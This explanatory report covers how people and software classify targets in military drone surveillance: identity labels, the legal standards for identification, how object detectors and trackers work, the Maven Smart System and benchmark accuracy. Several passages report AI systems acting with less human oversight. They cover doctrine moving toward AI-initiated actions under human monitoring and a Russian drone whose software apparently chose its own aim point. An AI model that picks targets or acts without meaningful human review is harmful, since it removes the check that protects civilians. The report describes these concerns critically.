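# How people and machines classify targets in drone surveillance and reconnaissance

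## What is being classified, by whom and to what standard

Target classification in drone surveillance and reconnaissance means deciding from a camera image and other intelligence what a person or object is and whose side it is on. Surveillance is watching a place or person over time. Reconnaissance is going to look at something to answer a particular question, such as whether a bridge is still standing. Armed forces use uncrewed aircraft for both, and software now does much of the image analysis. The result is often only a label on a map, but sometimes a commander orders a strike because of it.

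In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a drone circles over a dirt road at dusk, and its camera shows three men beside a pickup truck. One of them is holding something long and thin. After ten minutes the other two begin to dig at the edge of the road, and the crew has to say who the men are.

On a large military drone, the pilot flies the aircraft from a ground station, and a sensor operator in the next seat steers the camera. Imagery analysts, often at another base, watch the same video and type what they see into a chat window, such as "three adult males, one possible weapon". A commander decides what to do, sometimes while watching the video and sometimes from the reports alone. This report calls all these people operators because each helps to judge what the feed shows. A legal adviser may sit near the commander. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers,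 describes how the adviser helps to draft and explain the rules of engagement, which are orders on when troops may use force, while the commander stays responsible for them. Much of the information these people pass to each other is in words, and a qualifier such as "possible" can be lost along the way.

### Four levels of judgement

The question of who the men are breaks down into four judgements:

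- Detection is noticing that something of interest is in the image, here some warm shapes against a cooler road.
- Recognition is telling what kind of thing it is: people, and a pickup truck.
- Identification goes down to the type or the individual, so that the truck becomes a particular model and one of the men gets a name.
- Classification places the person or object in a category, which for these purposes mostly means friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown.

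The levels don't have to come in that order. A crew may classify a man as hostile without learning his name, or know who he is but not whose side he is on.

A sharper picture usually helps with detection, recognition and identification, because they concern physical facts. Allegiance is not a physical fact, although a physical fact can sometimes indicate it, as when only one army in a war drives a certain tank. If three men are wearing ordinary clothes, operators have to infer their allegiance from how they behave, where they are and who they are with. Detection software usually doesn't attempt this. It performs recognition, drawing a box around an object and labelling it "person" or "truck" with a confidence score.

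### The standard labels

Armed forces use a small set of identity labels so that ships, aircraft and headquarters can share one picture of the situation. The US Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014) takes its definitions from a NATO agreement, STANAG 1241, and applies them to a "track", meaning a series of related contacts on a display. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the men on the road.

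| Label | Meaning | What might justify it here |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet tried to identify the track | The camera has only just found them |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track without identifying it | The crew has watched and cannot tell |
| Friend | It belongs to a friendly nation, faction or group | An allied patrol confirms that they are its men |
| Assumed friend | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin suggest a friend | They drove out of an allied base |
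| Neutral | The signs indicate that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | They mend a water pipe and drive home to a farm |
| Suspect | It is potentially hostile | They are digging where bombs have gone off before |
| Hostile | The signs indicate a threat to friendly forces | One of them lowers an artillery shell into the hole |

The neutral label requires evidence. A man nobody knows anything about is labelled unknown, and none of these labels means "civilian" (the standard has separate icons for civilians). Some of its rarer labels show how well the scheme suits aircraft and ships. A "zombie" is a suspect aircraft that obeys air traffic control, and a "traveler" is a suspect surface track on a recognised route. Both remain suspect even though they are behaving normally. That seems sensible for a bomber that might be hiding in an airway, but much less acceptable for a man driving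 to market.

Even "hostile" is not permission to shoot. The definition includes the warning that the label "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage".

### Positive identification

US forces require positive identification (PID) before an attack. In American usage, the term has two meanings that are hard to reconcile.

One definition of positive identification (PID) is based on technique. The Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) defines it in its glossary as identification "derived from observation and analysis of target characteristics", including visual recognition, electronic sensors, friend-or-foe systems (radio devices that answer a coded query) and "other physics-based identification techniques". This works well for a radar or a fighter jet, but less well for men by a truck, who carry no transponder. The definition also sets no required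 degree of certainty.

The other meaning of PID is a level of confidence. US rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan treated PID as a "reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. This is the standard that matters for the three men, and the camera alone can't settle whether it is met, because "legitimate" is a legal conclusion. The Joint Staff leaves each combatant command (the headquarters responsible for a region or a function) to set its own PID processes and requirements.

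Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* examined guidance from the first Trump administration that reportedly required reasonable certainty about the "specific, approved terrorist target". According to the analysis, an implicit precondition is that somebody has already determined that the individual is a terrorist target. A crew can therefore correctly identify the man on the screen as the man on the list even when the list is wrong.

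### Who may be attacked

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. The display label can therefore differ from the legal status. The crew may properly mark the men as suspect, but the men are still civilians for the purpose of an attack while the doubt lasts.

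The United States has not joined the Protocol, and for some years its military lawyers rejected the presumption. In its 2015 Law of War Manual, the Defense Department flatly denied that customary law included any such rule. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of commentaries from West Point's Lieber Institute, recounts that leading experts called this position a "clear error". The series also reproduces the 2015 manual's argument that a presumption would probably increase the danger to civilians, because a defender who benefits from doubt has a reason to create it.

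On 11 July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed its position. Commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives, as quoted by the Lieber Institute. It is hard to tell how much this changes in practice. The manual makes the presumption a starting point for good-faith judgement and includes a footnote against reading too much into it. In its summary, the department added that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance".

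None of these texts gives a number for the required certainty. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat it as a particular threshold at which the attacker is "certain enough". According to Just Security, the legal minimum instead varies with conditions on the ground. Two careful commanders could look at the same video and disagree about whether it meets the standard.

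They could also disagree about which facts are relevant, because a person can become targetable through either membership or conduct. Soldiers are targetable because they are soldiers, and under an approach proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), members of an armed group with a "continuous combat function" do not count as civilians either. Under the ICRC's guidance, civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* likewise says that a civilian who joins in the fighting remains a civilian but loses protection for as long as the participation lasts. A man who farms by day and fights at night is therefore hard to classify.

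US rules of engagement make a similar distinction. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act, unless those members are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight. *Rules of Engagement* describes this as a change in the basis for engagement, which "shifts from conduct to status". Against people outside such a force, troops acting in self-defence need a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, so whether a threat qualifies can be disputed.

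The crew needs different evidence for each of the two routes. If the men belong to a declared hostile force, the classification depends on proof of membership, whether they are digging or eating supper. If they do not, it depends on whether the hole is for a bomb or a drain.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the crew must in the end call each man hostile or not hostile. There are four possible outcomes.

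| | He is hostile | He is not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Crew calls him hostile** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Crew calls him not hostile** | Miss | Correct rejection |

A false alarm can harm the person wrongly identified as a target and anyone near him. The victims may be civilians, or friendly troops whom the crew has mistaken for the enemy. Even without a strike, a false alarm can lead to a raid, detention or weeks of surveillance. A miss can harm other people, such as soldiers or villagers who later use the road. A strike on a correctly identified target can also harm civilians. Just Security separates whether the target is legitimate from whether the incidental loss of civilian life would be excessive, and correct classification settles only the first question.

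With the same evidence, a crew can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Say *p* is the probability that the man is hostile, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Calling him hostile has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and calling him not hostile has an expected cost of *pM*. The first is smaller when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold for applying the label is 50%. If a false alarm is nine times worse, the threshold is 90%. Drone crews don't do this calculation, but it shows why people who agree about the picture may disagree about the label. A patrol under fire will consider a miss much worse than the family in the next house would. Better evidence can resolve the disagreement, and a crew that is only watching can often get some by leaving the label at "unknown" and staying another hour.

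### Who does the classifying

When the judgement is entirely human, operators watch raw video and do all four levels of the work themselves. This can require more analysts than are available. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan produced more drone video than trained analysts could watch, and some footage was never reviewed.

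The usual remedy is to let the machine suggest and the human decide. Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, works this way. Computer-vision models mark potential targets in satellite or drone video with yellow boxes, and analysts review the labels. A user can then pick a detected target, compare the available aircraft or weapons and order the strike, all on the same screen. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which is over forty an hour. The people using the system have to keep up with that pace, though planners may have vetted many of the targets beforehand, so the time anybody spent on each cannot be worked out from the rate.

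The label a machine suggests matters as much as how fast it suggests it. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, published by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, is a fictional account of an attack in which software watches four people load trucks and labels them "military-aged males" from their size and gait. The label is a form of recognition based on a guess at age and sex, but it sounds like a finding about allegiance. The analyst in the story has three minutes to review an earlier machine score and accepts it, which is an example of automation bias.

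In the remaining arrangement, the machine selects targets within limits that people set beforehand. For example, a loitering munition may search a fixed area for radar signals and dive on the source. The weapon recognises a type of signal, but someone has already classified the targets by deciding that any such radar in that area, during those hours, would be hostile. No operator looks at the particular radar before the weapon strikes it, so an operator can't catch the error if that assumption is wrong.

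The borders between these arrangements are disputed. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. US targeting doctrine is also changing. Bloomberg reporters reviewed an April 2026 revision and, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, described a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision also predicts that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

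Both statements can be true, since the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present. But monitoring is a different job from deciding. If a machine only suggests an action, nothing happens to the men by the truck until somebody acts, whereas if the machine initiates the action, the operator monitoring it may have to intervene to stop it, even when tired, busy or unsure.

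## How software turns video into labelled objects

Detection software processes video one still image, or frame, at a time, typically thirty a second. A high-definition frame is a grid of about two million pixels, and each pixel is a few numbers for brightness and colour. When the drone over the dirt road sends a frame showing the pickup and the three men, the software has to turn those numbers into a few boxes, each with a word and a score.

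### Candidate boxes

A neural network, which is a very long calculation whose constants come from training, takes in the pixels and outputs boxes that might contain objects, far more than there are objects in the picture. In Faster R-CNN, a popular older design, the network proposes between a thousand and a million boxes, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). It scores each box for whether it contains any object, discards those with low scores, and then classifies the rest.

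Many newer designs predict boxes and classes in a single pass. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from YOLO, the family of detectors that industry uses most for live video. One of the model's two modes produces 8,400 candidates per image, each with four numbers for the box and one score for every class on the model's list. Depending on its size, the model takes between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds per image on a server graphics chip, well within the limit of about 33 milliseconds for live video.

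Many detectors calculate the confidence score by multiplying two numbers. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) defines the score as the probability that the box contains an object of any kind, multiplied by the probability of the class. The following example scores a few candidates from the road, using invented numbers and a confidence threshold of 0.4.

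| Candidate box | Object × class | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.95 × 0.80 | 0.76 | Stays |
| Truck again, 10 pixels to the right | 0.90 × 0.70 | 0.63 | Goes, as a duplicate |
| First man | 0.90 × 0.90 | 0.81 | Stays |
| Second man | 0.90 × 0.80 | 0.72 | Stays |
| Third man, 3 pixels from the second | 0.80 × 0.75 | 0.60 | Goes, as a duplicate |
| Long thin object, class "rifle" | 0.50 × 0.50 | 0.25 | Goes, below the threshold |

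To find duplicates, the software measures how far two boxes overlap. The measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely two boxes match by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. It is 0 for boxes that don't overlap and 1 for identical boxes. Suppose two boxes around a truck are each 40 pixels wide and 20 high, so each covers 800 pixels. If one lies 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 30 × 20 = 600 pixels. Together they cover 800 + 800 − 600 = 1,000 pixels, so the IoU is 600 / 1,000 = 0.6.

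The usual clean-up procedure is non-maximum suppression. It sorts the boxes by score, keeps the top one, deletes any box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the next remaining box (*Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, 2021). *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) gives 0.5 as the typical overlap limit, so the procedure deletes the second truck box.

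The procedure also removes the third man's box. His box and his neighbour's are each 10 pixels wide and 20 high, and they share 140 of the 260 pixels they cover, for an IoU of 0.54. The procedure cannot distinguish two boxes on one man from boxes on two men standing close together. A crew watching the video would probably notice the third man, but an automatic count of people at the site would be one short.

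YOLO26 can skip non-maximum suppression. By default, it uses a network trained to output one box per object, with at most 300 boxes per image, so no fixed overlap rule deletes a neighbouring object's box. The network may still put a single box around two people. According to Jocher and colleagues, the mode that uses non-maximum suppression is typically slightly more accurate.

### What a confidence score is worth

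The possible rifle disappeared because its score fell below the threshold, and the operator cannot see from the screen that it was ever a candidate. At a threshold of 0.2 it would have appeared, probably along with many shovels and fence posts mislabelled as rifles. The threshold fixes the trade-off between misses and false alarms in advance for every frame, and the person who sets it may be an engineer who never meets the crew.

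*Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) warns that there is no strong theoretical basis for reading a confidence score of 0.76 as a 76% chance that the object is a truck. Some detectors give high scores to incorrect boxes, while others give low scores to correct ones. An operator who has learned how far to trust a score of 0.7 on one system may have to learn it again after an update.

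The score therefore can't be used directly as *p* in the rule *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*), because *p* must be a real probability. Even perfect calibration wouldn't fix this, because *p* is the probability that a man is hostile and the software has estimated only the probability that he is a person.

### Where the classes come from

To train the network, annotators draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and give each box a class. The network then produces its own boxes for the same images, and a formula adds up penalties for boxes in the wrong place, scores that are too high or too low, and wrong classes. The training program adjusts the network's constants slightly to reduce the total. Standard training for YOLO models needs roughly 600 passes through all the images to give competitive results.

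A model with a fixed list of classes can only give objects labels from that list. COCO, the public image collection on which Jocher and colleagues report their main results, has 80 everyday classes, including person, truck and baseball bat, but not rifle, shovel or tank. A model with only these classes can't label a rifle correctly, however sharp the picture is. It will either leave the rifle unmarked or give it the nearest class, which might be baseball bat.

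Military developers add their own classes, and some of the names may imply allegiance. If annotators label every tank of a certain model "enemy tank", the network will learn that model's shape and output "enemy tank" wherever it appears, even when friendly forces have captured the tank and are driving it. Men in ordinary clothes don't even have a distinctive shape that the network could learn to associate with one side.

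A network can fail to learn from very small objects, which are common in pictures taken from high altitude. It summarises the image on a coarser grid, and in earlier YOLO models the box around an object smaller than a grid cell might contain no grid point, which left the object out of training. YOLO26 avoids this by temporarily enlarging tiny boxes when it matches them to grid points.

Open-vocabulary detectors let users search for objects outside the fixed list. YOLOE-26, an extension of the same model, converts a typed phrase and each region of the image into lists of numbers and scores how well they match, so a user can search for "man with a shovel" without retraining the model. It also accepts an example picture, which helps with objects that are hard to describe. If a user types "insurgent", the model will return a score for that too, but the score measures only how closely a region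 resembles what the training data associated with such words.

### From one frame to a track on a map

Tracking software links the boxes in one frame to the boxes in the next. The tracker uses each object's recent movement to predict where its box should be in the new frame. It compares the prediction with the new boxes, by overlap and often by appearance, and gives the best match the same identity number. If a man walks behind a truck and no new box matches his, the tracker keeps his number for a while and then drops it, and he may get a new one when he reappears.

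A worse error occurs when two men cross paths and the tracker swaps their numbers. If one of them buried something a minute earlier, the record now attributes it to the other. Ten minutes of video contain 18,000 frames, and a swap in one of them can make the records wrong for all the frames that follow. Tracking is also harder when the detector finds a man in one frame and misses him in the next. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* treats consistency, or how similarly a detector behaves on two similar images, as a separate property from accuracy. A detector can be consistent and still wrong, for example by missing the same man in every frame.

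Geolocation gives the object a position on the map. The software uses the drone's position, the camera's direction and a model of the terrain to calculate where the line of sight meets the ground. A small error in the camera's direction causes a larger position error as distance increases. At 5 kilometres, a pointing error of a tenth of a degree shifts the line of sight by about 9 metres, which can become about 17 metres on the ground if the camera is pointed 30 degrees below horizontal. An error of that size hardly matters on an empty road, but in a town it can place the object at the house next door. Anyone who then looks up the coordinates in a list of protected sites will be checking the wrong building.

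The operator then sees a box on the video or an icon on the map, usually with the class and sometimes with the score. A filter may limit the alerts, for example to trucks that stop near a certain bridge after dark. "Truck" is not one of the standard identity labels, so a person, or a rule that a person wrote, has to turn it into "unknown" or "suspect".

### Adding other sensors

Military drones often also carry an infrared camera, and the same kind of network can process its images if developers have trained it on similar ones. Infrared cameras detect differences in heat, so they work in the dark. They don't record colour, so a uniform and a tracksuit may look much the same. Around dawn and dusk, an object can briefly fade from view because it matches the temperature of the ground behind it. Radar works through cloud and can measure speed, but it reveals little about who is in a vehicle.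 Intercepted radio or telephone signals can sometimes provide a name, but the position that comes with them may be rough.

To combine these sources, software places each report on a common map and clock and decides which reports belong to the same object. That decision can be difficult even when the reports are accurate. If an interception puts a wanted man's telephone within 50 metres of the truck, the telephone could belong to any of three men, be lying in the truck, or have been borrowed by someone else. Linking it to the man nearest the centre of that 50-metre circle would produce a confident identification that could be wrong.

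### Recognising a particular person

Detection software can find a person without being able to tell who it is. To identify people, other networks convert each picture of a person into a list of numbers, so that pictures of the same person give similar lists. A computer can then compare a new list with stored ones and calculate a similarity score. As with detection, a threshold determines which scores count as a match.

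Face recognition degrades the most with distance. If a zoomed-in camera covers a strip 35 metres wide at a range of 1 kilometre, with 1,920 pixels across the frame, each pixel covers about 1.8 centimetres. A man is then over 90 pixels tall, but his face is only about 8 pixels wide. At 5 kilometres with the same lens, he is still about 19 pixels tall, but his face is less than two pixels wide. A steep view from above makes recognition even harder, because it shows mainly hair or a hat.

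Gait recognition uses the way someone walks, which is visible from further away. A heavy load, different shoes or rough ground can change a person's gait. Re-identification matches a person across cameras or after a gap in the video, mostly by clothing and build. It can show that a man at a well resembles a man seen at a truck an hour earlier, but it doesn't supply his name, and it may fail if he changes clothes.

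Current research combines these cues. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has paid for work on recognising people at long range and from drones under a programme called BRIAR. FarSight, a system that Michigan State University developed under BRIAR, merges evidence from the face, gait and body shape, and is designed to restore faces blurred by turbulent air. Researchers test such systems on volunteers who have supplied good reference pictures, but there may be no reference picture of a stranger filmed by a drone.

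Recognising military equipment at long range is much easier, because one tank looks like another of its type. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that software on board drones used to recognise targets from 300 metres away, and now does so from an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The models need constant updates with new data because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage.

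### Software that describes the scene

A vision-language model takes in an image, often with a question, and writes text. Given the frame from the road, it might write "two men dig beside a road while a third stands by a truck". This describes what the people are doing and how they relate to each other, which a set of boxes cannot express. Jocher and colleagues note that some detectors now also use a language model to name or caption whatever is in each box, without a list of classes.

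A detector gives each label a confidence score, however poorly calibrated, so software can drop labels that score below a threshold. Models that describe images in sentences have no such threshold, and their descriptions can go into a report with nothing to mark the least certain words. "Two men dig beside a road" and "two men bury an object beside a road" could describe the same pixels, but only the second suggests a bomb. These models also sometimes add details that are not in the image.

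### Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System brings these parts together. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to military work, with Google as an early partner. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor. "Maven" now refers to both the recognition models and the platform that displays their output, which is one reason claims about what it does can be confusing.

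Maven used 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by CSIS. People in the industry say the number has since risen a lot. The sources include drone video, satellite images, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many came from equipment with incompatible data formats, and analysts used to walk between terminals collecting printouts. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said that assembling the data took 97% of the time and analysing it took 3%.

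Maven shows all of this on one map, including the yellow boxes. CSIS says that analysts can check the labels quickly and easily, and that the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* uses the strike on a school in Minab to argue that targeting has outpaced people's ability to verify it. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia reduced harm.

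The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Another official said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war in Iran, or about 340 a day. Maven also processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

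Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were added to Maven later and do not draw the boxes. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. Users can also ask the models questions in ordinary language or have them work through documents.

Accounts differ on whether the language models have helped to choose targets. Maven at first used Anthropic's Claude as its language model, and Defense One reports that Claude did not directly recommend targets and mainly helped the other components work together. But TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* relays a BBC report in which sources said that data from satellite and drone images went to Claude and other language models, which helped to identify possible military targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.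 These accounts may be closer than they seem, because a model that summarises thousands of detections on one page can affect which targets people consider without recommending any, since people are unlikely to look again at what it leaves out.

The Pentagon has since stopped using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that some military departments have used OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months.

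After a person validates a label, how much further human judgement is applied depends on how the customer sets up the software. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan that once a person approves a target, the platform can automate the remaining steps between the sensor and the weapon (*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In one example, it sends the target to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. If the pilot doesn't question the classification, no one checks it again after the approval.

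### Classification on board the drone

All of this requires a radio link or a cable between the drone and its operators. In Ukraine, jamming often breaks the radio link, and drone pilots have become prime targets. Both armies have therefore moved some of the software onto the drone. This onboard software usually handles only the "last mile". A pilot picks the target on the screen, and the drone then follows it to impact without further help. The software is only tracking a target that the pilot has already classified.

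In a more autonomous design, the drone picks the target itself. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone of this kind killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Operators had programmed the drone, a small fixed-wing model called Molniya, to fly to the petrol station. Near the site, its software was to choose the exact aim point by finding a type of object its developers had trained it to recognise, most likely propane tanks.

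Human operators chose a petrol station as the drone's destination and left the software to pick a spot within it. On its approach, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The deaths therefore resulted from a flying error, and there is no sign that the software mistook anybody for a soldier or assessed people at all.

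The drone had a camera but no antenna, and none of the half-dozen drones in its group emitted radio signals. This is not enough to show that the drone was choosing for itself, because a drone on a preprogrammed route needs no antenna either. El País (Uruguay)'s *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos*, a Spanish text of the investigation, makes this point and adds that such a drone would not need the Nvidia minicomputer on board. Ukrainian officials say the computer was unencrypted, and that they found terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target the drone could recognise.

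Autonomous target selection looks like the best explanation. The strongest evidence is the code, but the claims about it come from Ukraine, one side in the war, and nobody outside the country seems to have examined the code. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia confirmed were its products. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

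Ukraine has run similar tests in occupied Crimea, against fuel stores and military equipment. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the tests had killed no civilians. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027. In Zaporizhzhia, the defences now include plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to keep image-recognition software from identifying the tanks.

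## How accurate the software is and what limits it

The detail in an image limits every later judgement about what it shows. If a long, thin object in a man's hands is half a pixel thick, even a better model or a more experienced operator can only guess what it is from its surroundings. Engineers have been able to estimate this limit since 1958, although their method applies to people looking at screens, not to software.

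### How much detail each judgement needs

John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, measured detail in line pairs, each made up of one dark stripe and one light stripe side by side. If the narrowest stripes an observer can tell apart are one-eighth as wide as a truck, the image has four line pairs of detail across the truck. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists the detail observers need to succeed half the time: about 1 line pair for detection, 4 for recognition (is it a jeep or a tank?) and 6.4 for identification (which tank?).

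In 1974 Johnson and a colleague published an equation for the other probabilities. In its later form it is

P = r^E / (1 + r^E), with r = N / N50 and E = 2.7 + 0.7r.

N is the number of line pairs across the target, and N50 is the number that gives a 50% chance. A line pair takes at least two pixels, one dark and one light. If a standing person is treated as 0.75 metres across, a figure between his width and his height, he spans 7.5 pixels, or 3.75 line pairs, at 10 centimetres per pixel. N50 for recognition is 4, so r is 3.75 / 4 = 0.94, E is 3.36 and P is 45%.

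The table gives the results for three pixel sizes. The distances are for the zoomed-in camera from the face-recognition example, which covers a strip 35 metres wide at 1 kilometre.

| Ground covered by one pixel | Distance | Line pairs across a person | Detection | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 2.7 km | 7.5 | over 99.9% | 93% | 64% |
| 10 cm | 5.5 km | 3.75 | 99.9% | 45% | 16% |
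| 20 cm | 11 km | 1.9 | 93% | 9% | 3% |

At 5.5 kilometres the crew will almost certainly notice that something is there, but will have slightly worse than even odds of telling what it is. Leachtenauer calculates from the same equation that a 90% chance needs 1.75 times as many line pairs as a 50% chance. A 90% chance of identification therefore needs 11.2 line pairs, and this camera would have to be within about 1.8 kilometres to provide them.

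Real conditions are usually worse than the table assumes. Two pixels per line pair is the theoretical minimum, and an experimenter in 1978 estimated that his display needed about three lines of the picture for each pair. At three pixels per line pair, the 45% in the table falls to 19%. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment in which observers needed 0.5 line pairs to detect a target half the time against a plain background, and 2.5 against a very cluttered one. At 2.5 line pairs, the 99.9% chance of detecting the man falls to 82%. The equation also assumes unlimited time to look, and it describes an average observer. In a 1969 test of reading small letters and numbers off a screen, individual scores ranged from 50% to 97%.

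The criteria are least reliable for thin objects such as rifles. Suppose an object is a metre long and 5 centimetres thick, and each pixel covers 10 centimetres. Johnson's original criteria use only the target's narrowest dimension and give a 2% chance of detecting it. ACQUIRE, a 1990 revision that uses both length and width and requires slightly fewer line pairs, gives 82%. Neither figure is very reliable here, because researchers fitted both versions mainly to military vehicles. But even ACQUIRE gives only about a 5% chance of recognising the object as a rifle rather than a shovel.

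The US Army has since switched to the Targeting Task Performance metric, which uses an equation of the same general form. None of these models covers whether a target is friendly or hostile.

### Precision, recall and mean average precision

Johnson's numbers are only a rough guide to software, which may pick up patterns that people overlook and miss things that are obvious to them. To measure a detector, testers run it on images in which annotators have already marked every object. A box usually counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the annotator's box with an IoU of at least 0.5. Two numbers then describe the errors:

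precision = correct boxes / all boxes the software drew

recall = correct boxes / all real objects in the images

Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many misses. Both change with the confidence threshold, as in this invented test on images of 100 people.

| Threshold | Boxes drawn | Correct boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 | 38 | 95% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 80 | 60 | 75% | 60% |
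| 0.1 | 320 | 80 | 25% | 80% |

Quoting only the 95% or only the 80% can make this detector sound excellent. Average precision (AP) avoids this problem by covering all thresholds. Testers lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve, so a detector that makes no errors scores 100%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP scores for all classes.

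Software with an mAP of 30% may find most of the objects, not just 30% of them, at a low confidence threshold, along with many false detections. The score also depends on how much the predicted box must overlap the true one. *EFSI-DETR* (2026) explains that AP50 accepts an IoU of 0.5, while plain AP averages the results for requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, so a high score requires much more accurate box placement.

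### Small people in benchmark images

A benchmark is a public set of labeled images on which researchers compare their models. VisDrone, a common benchmark for drones, contains images from 14 Chinese cities and has ten object classes, including pedestrian, car and bus. Most of its objects are small. *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026) reports that 68% are smaller than 32 × 32 pixels. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), which counts fewer objects in total, reports 54%, with 22% smaller than 16 × 16 pixels. Other sets are harder. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes a collection of beach scenes in which some people measure between 2 and 20 pixels.

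Scores on VisDrone are low compared with those on everyday photographs. *EFSI-DETR* reports 29.8% and 31.5% AP (48.8% and 51.1% AP50) for two versions of a detector designed for drone images. These are averages over all ten classes, so they don't show how well the software detects people.

*MQCODet* (2026) allows a rough comparison between detecting people and detecting vehicles. It describes a detector that combines colour and thermal images, and tests it on one dataset of pedestrians and another of vehicles. The detector scores 37.1% mAP on pedestrians and 66.1% on vehicles. At the looser AP50 standard, the scores are much closer, at 79.4% and 86.3%, so much of the difference seems to come from placing the box exactly rather than from finding the person. The mAP score also rises with the pedestrian's size, from 24.1% for small pedestrians to 60.4% for large ones, which is not far below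 the figure for vehicles. The two datasets contain different scenes, which may also explain some of the gap.

Placing a box exactly is very hard when a person is only a few pixels tall. Suppose a man is 2 pixels wide and 4 high, and the software draws a box of the right size one pixel to the side. The boxes share 4 of the 12 pixels they cover, so the IoU is 0.33, and under the usual rule this counts as both a false alarm and a miss. In *Moving Like a Human* (2026), researchers shrank VisDrone images to a width of 256 pixels for a very small onboard computer, which left the typical person 4.1 pixels tall. Their detector's AP was 44.4% when they required an overlap of 25%, and 11.1% when they required 50%.

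A box that is one pixel off still shows an operator where to point the camera, so strict scores understate how well the software does that job. They can also overstate its performance, particularly when it is used somewhere new.

### Maven's record

Published accuracy figures for military software are scarcer and vaguer than benchmark scores. The best-known ones come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which began using Maven in exercises in 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes one exercise in which the software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as the target. Soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

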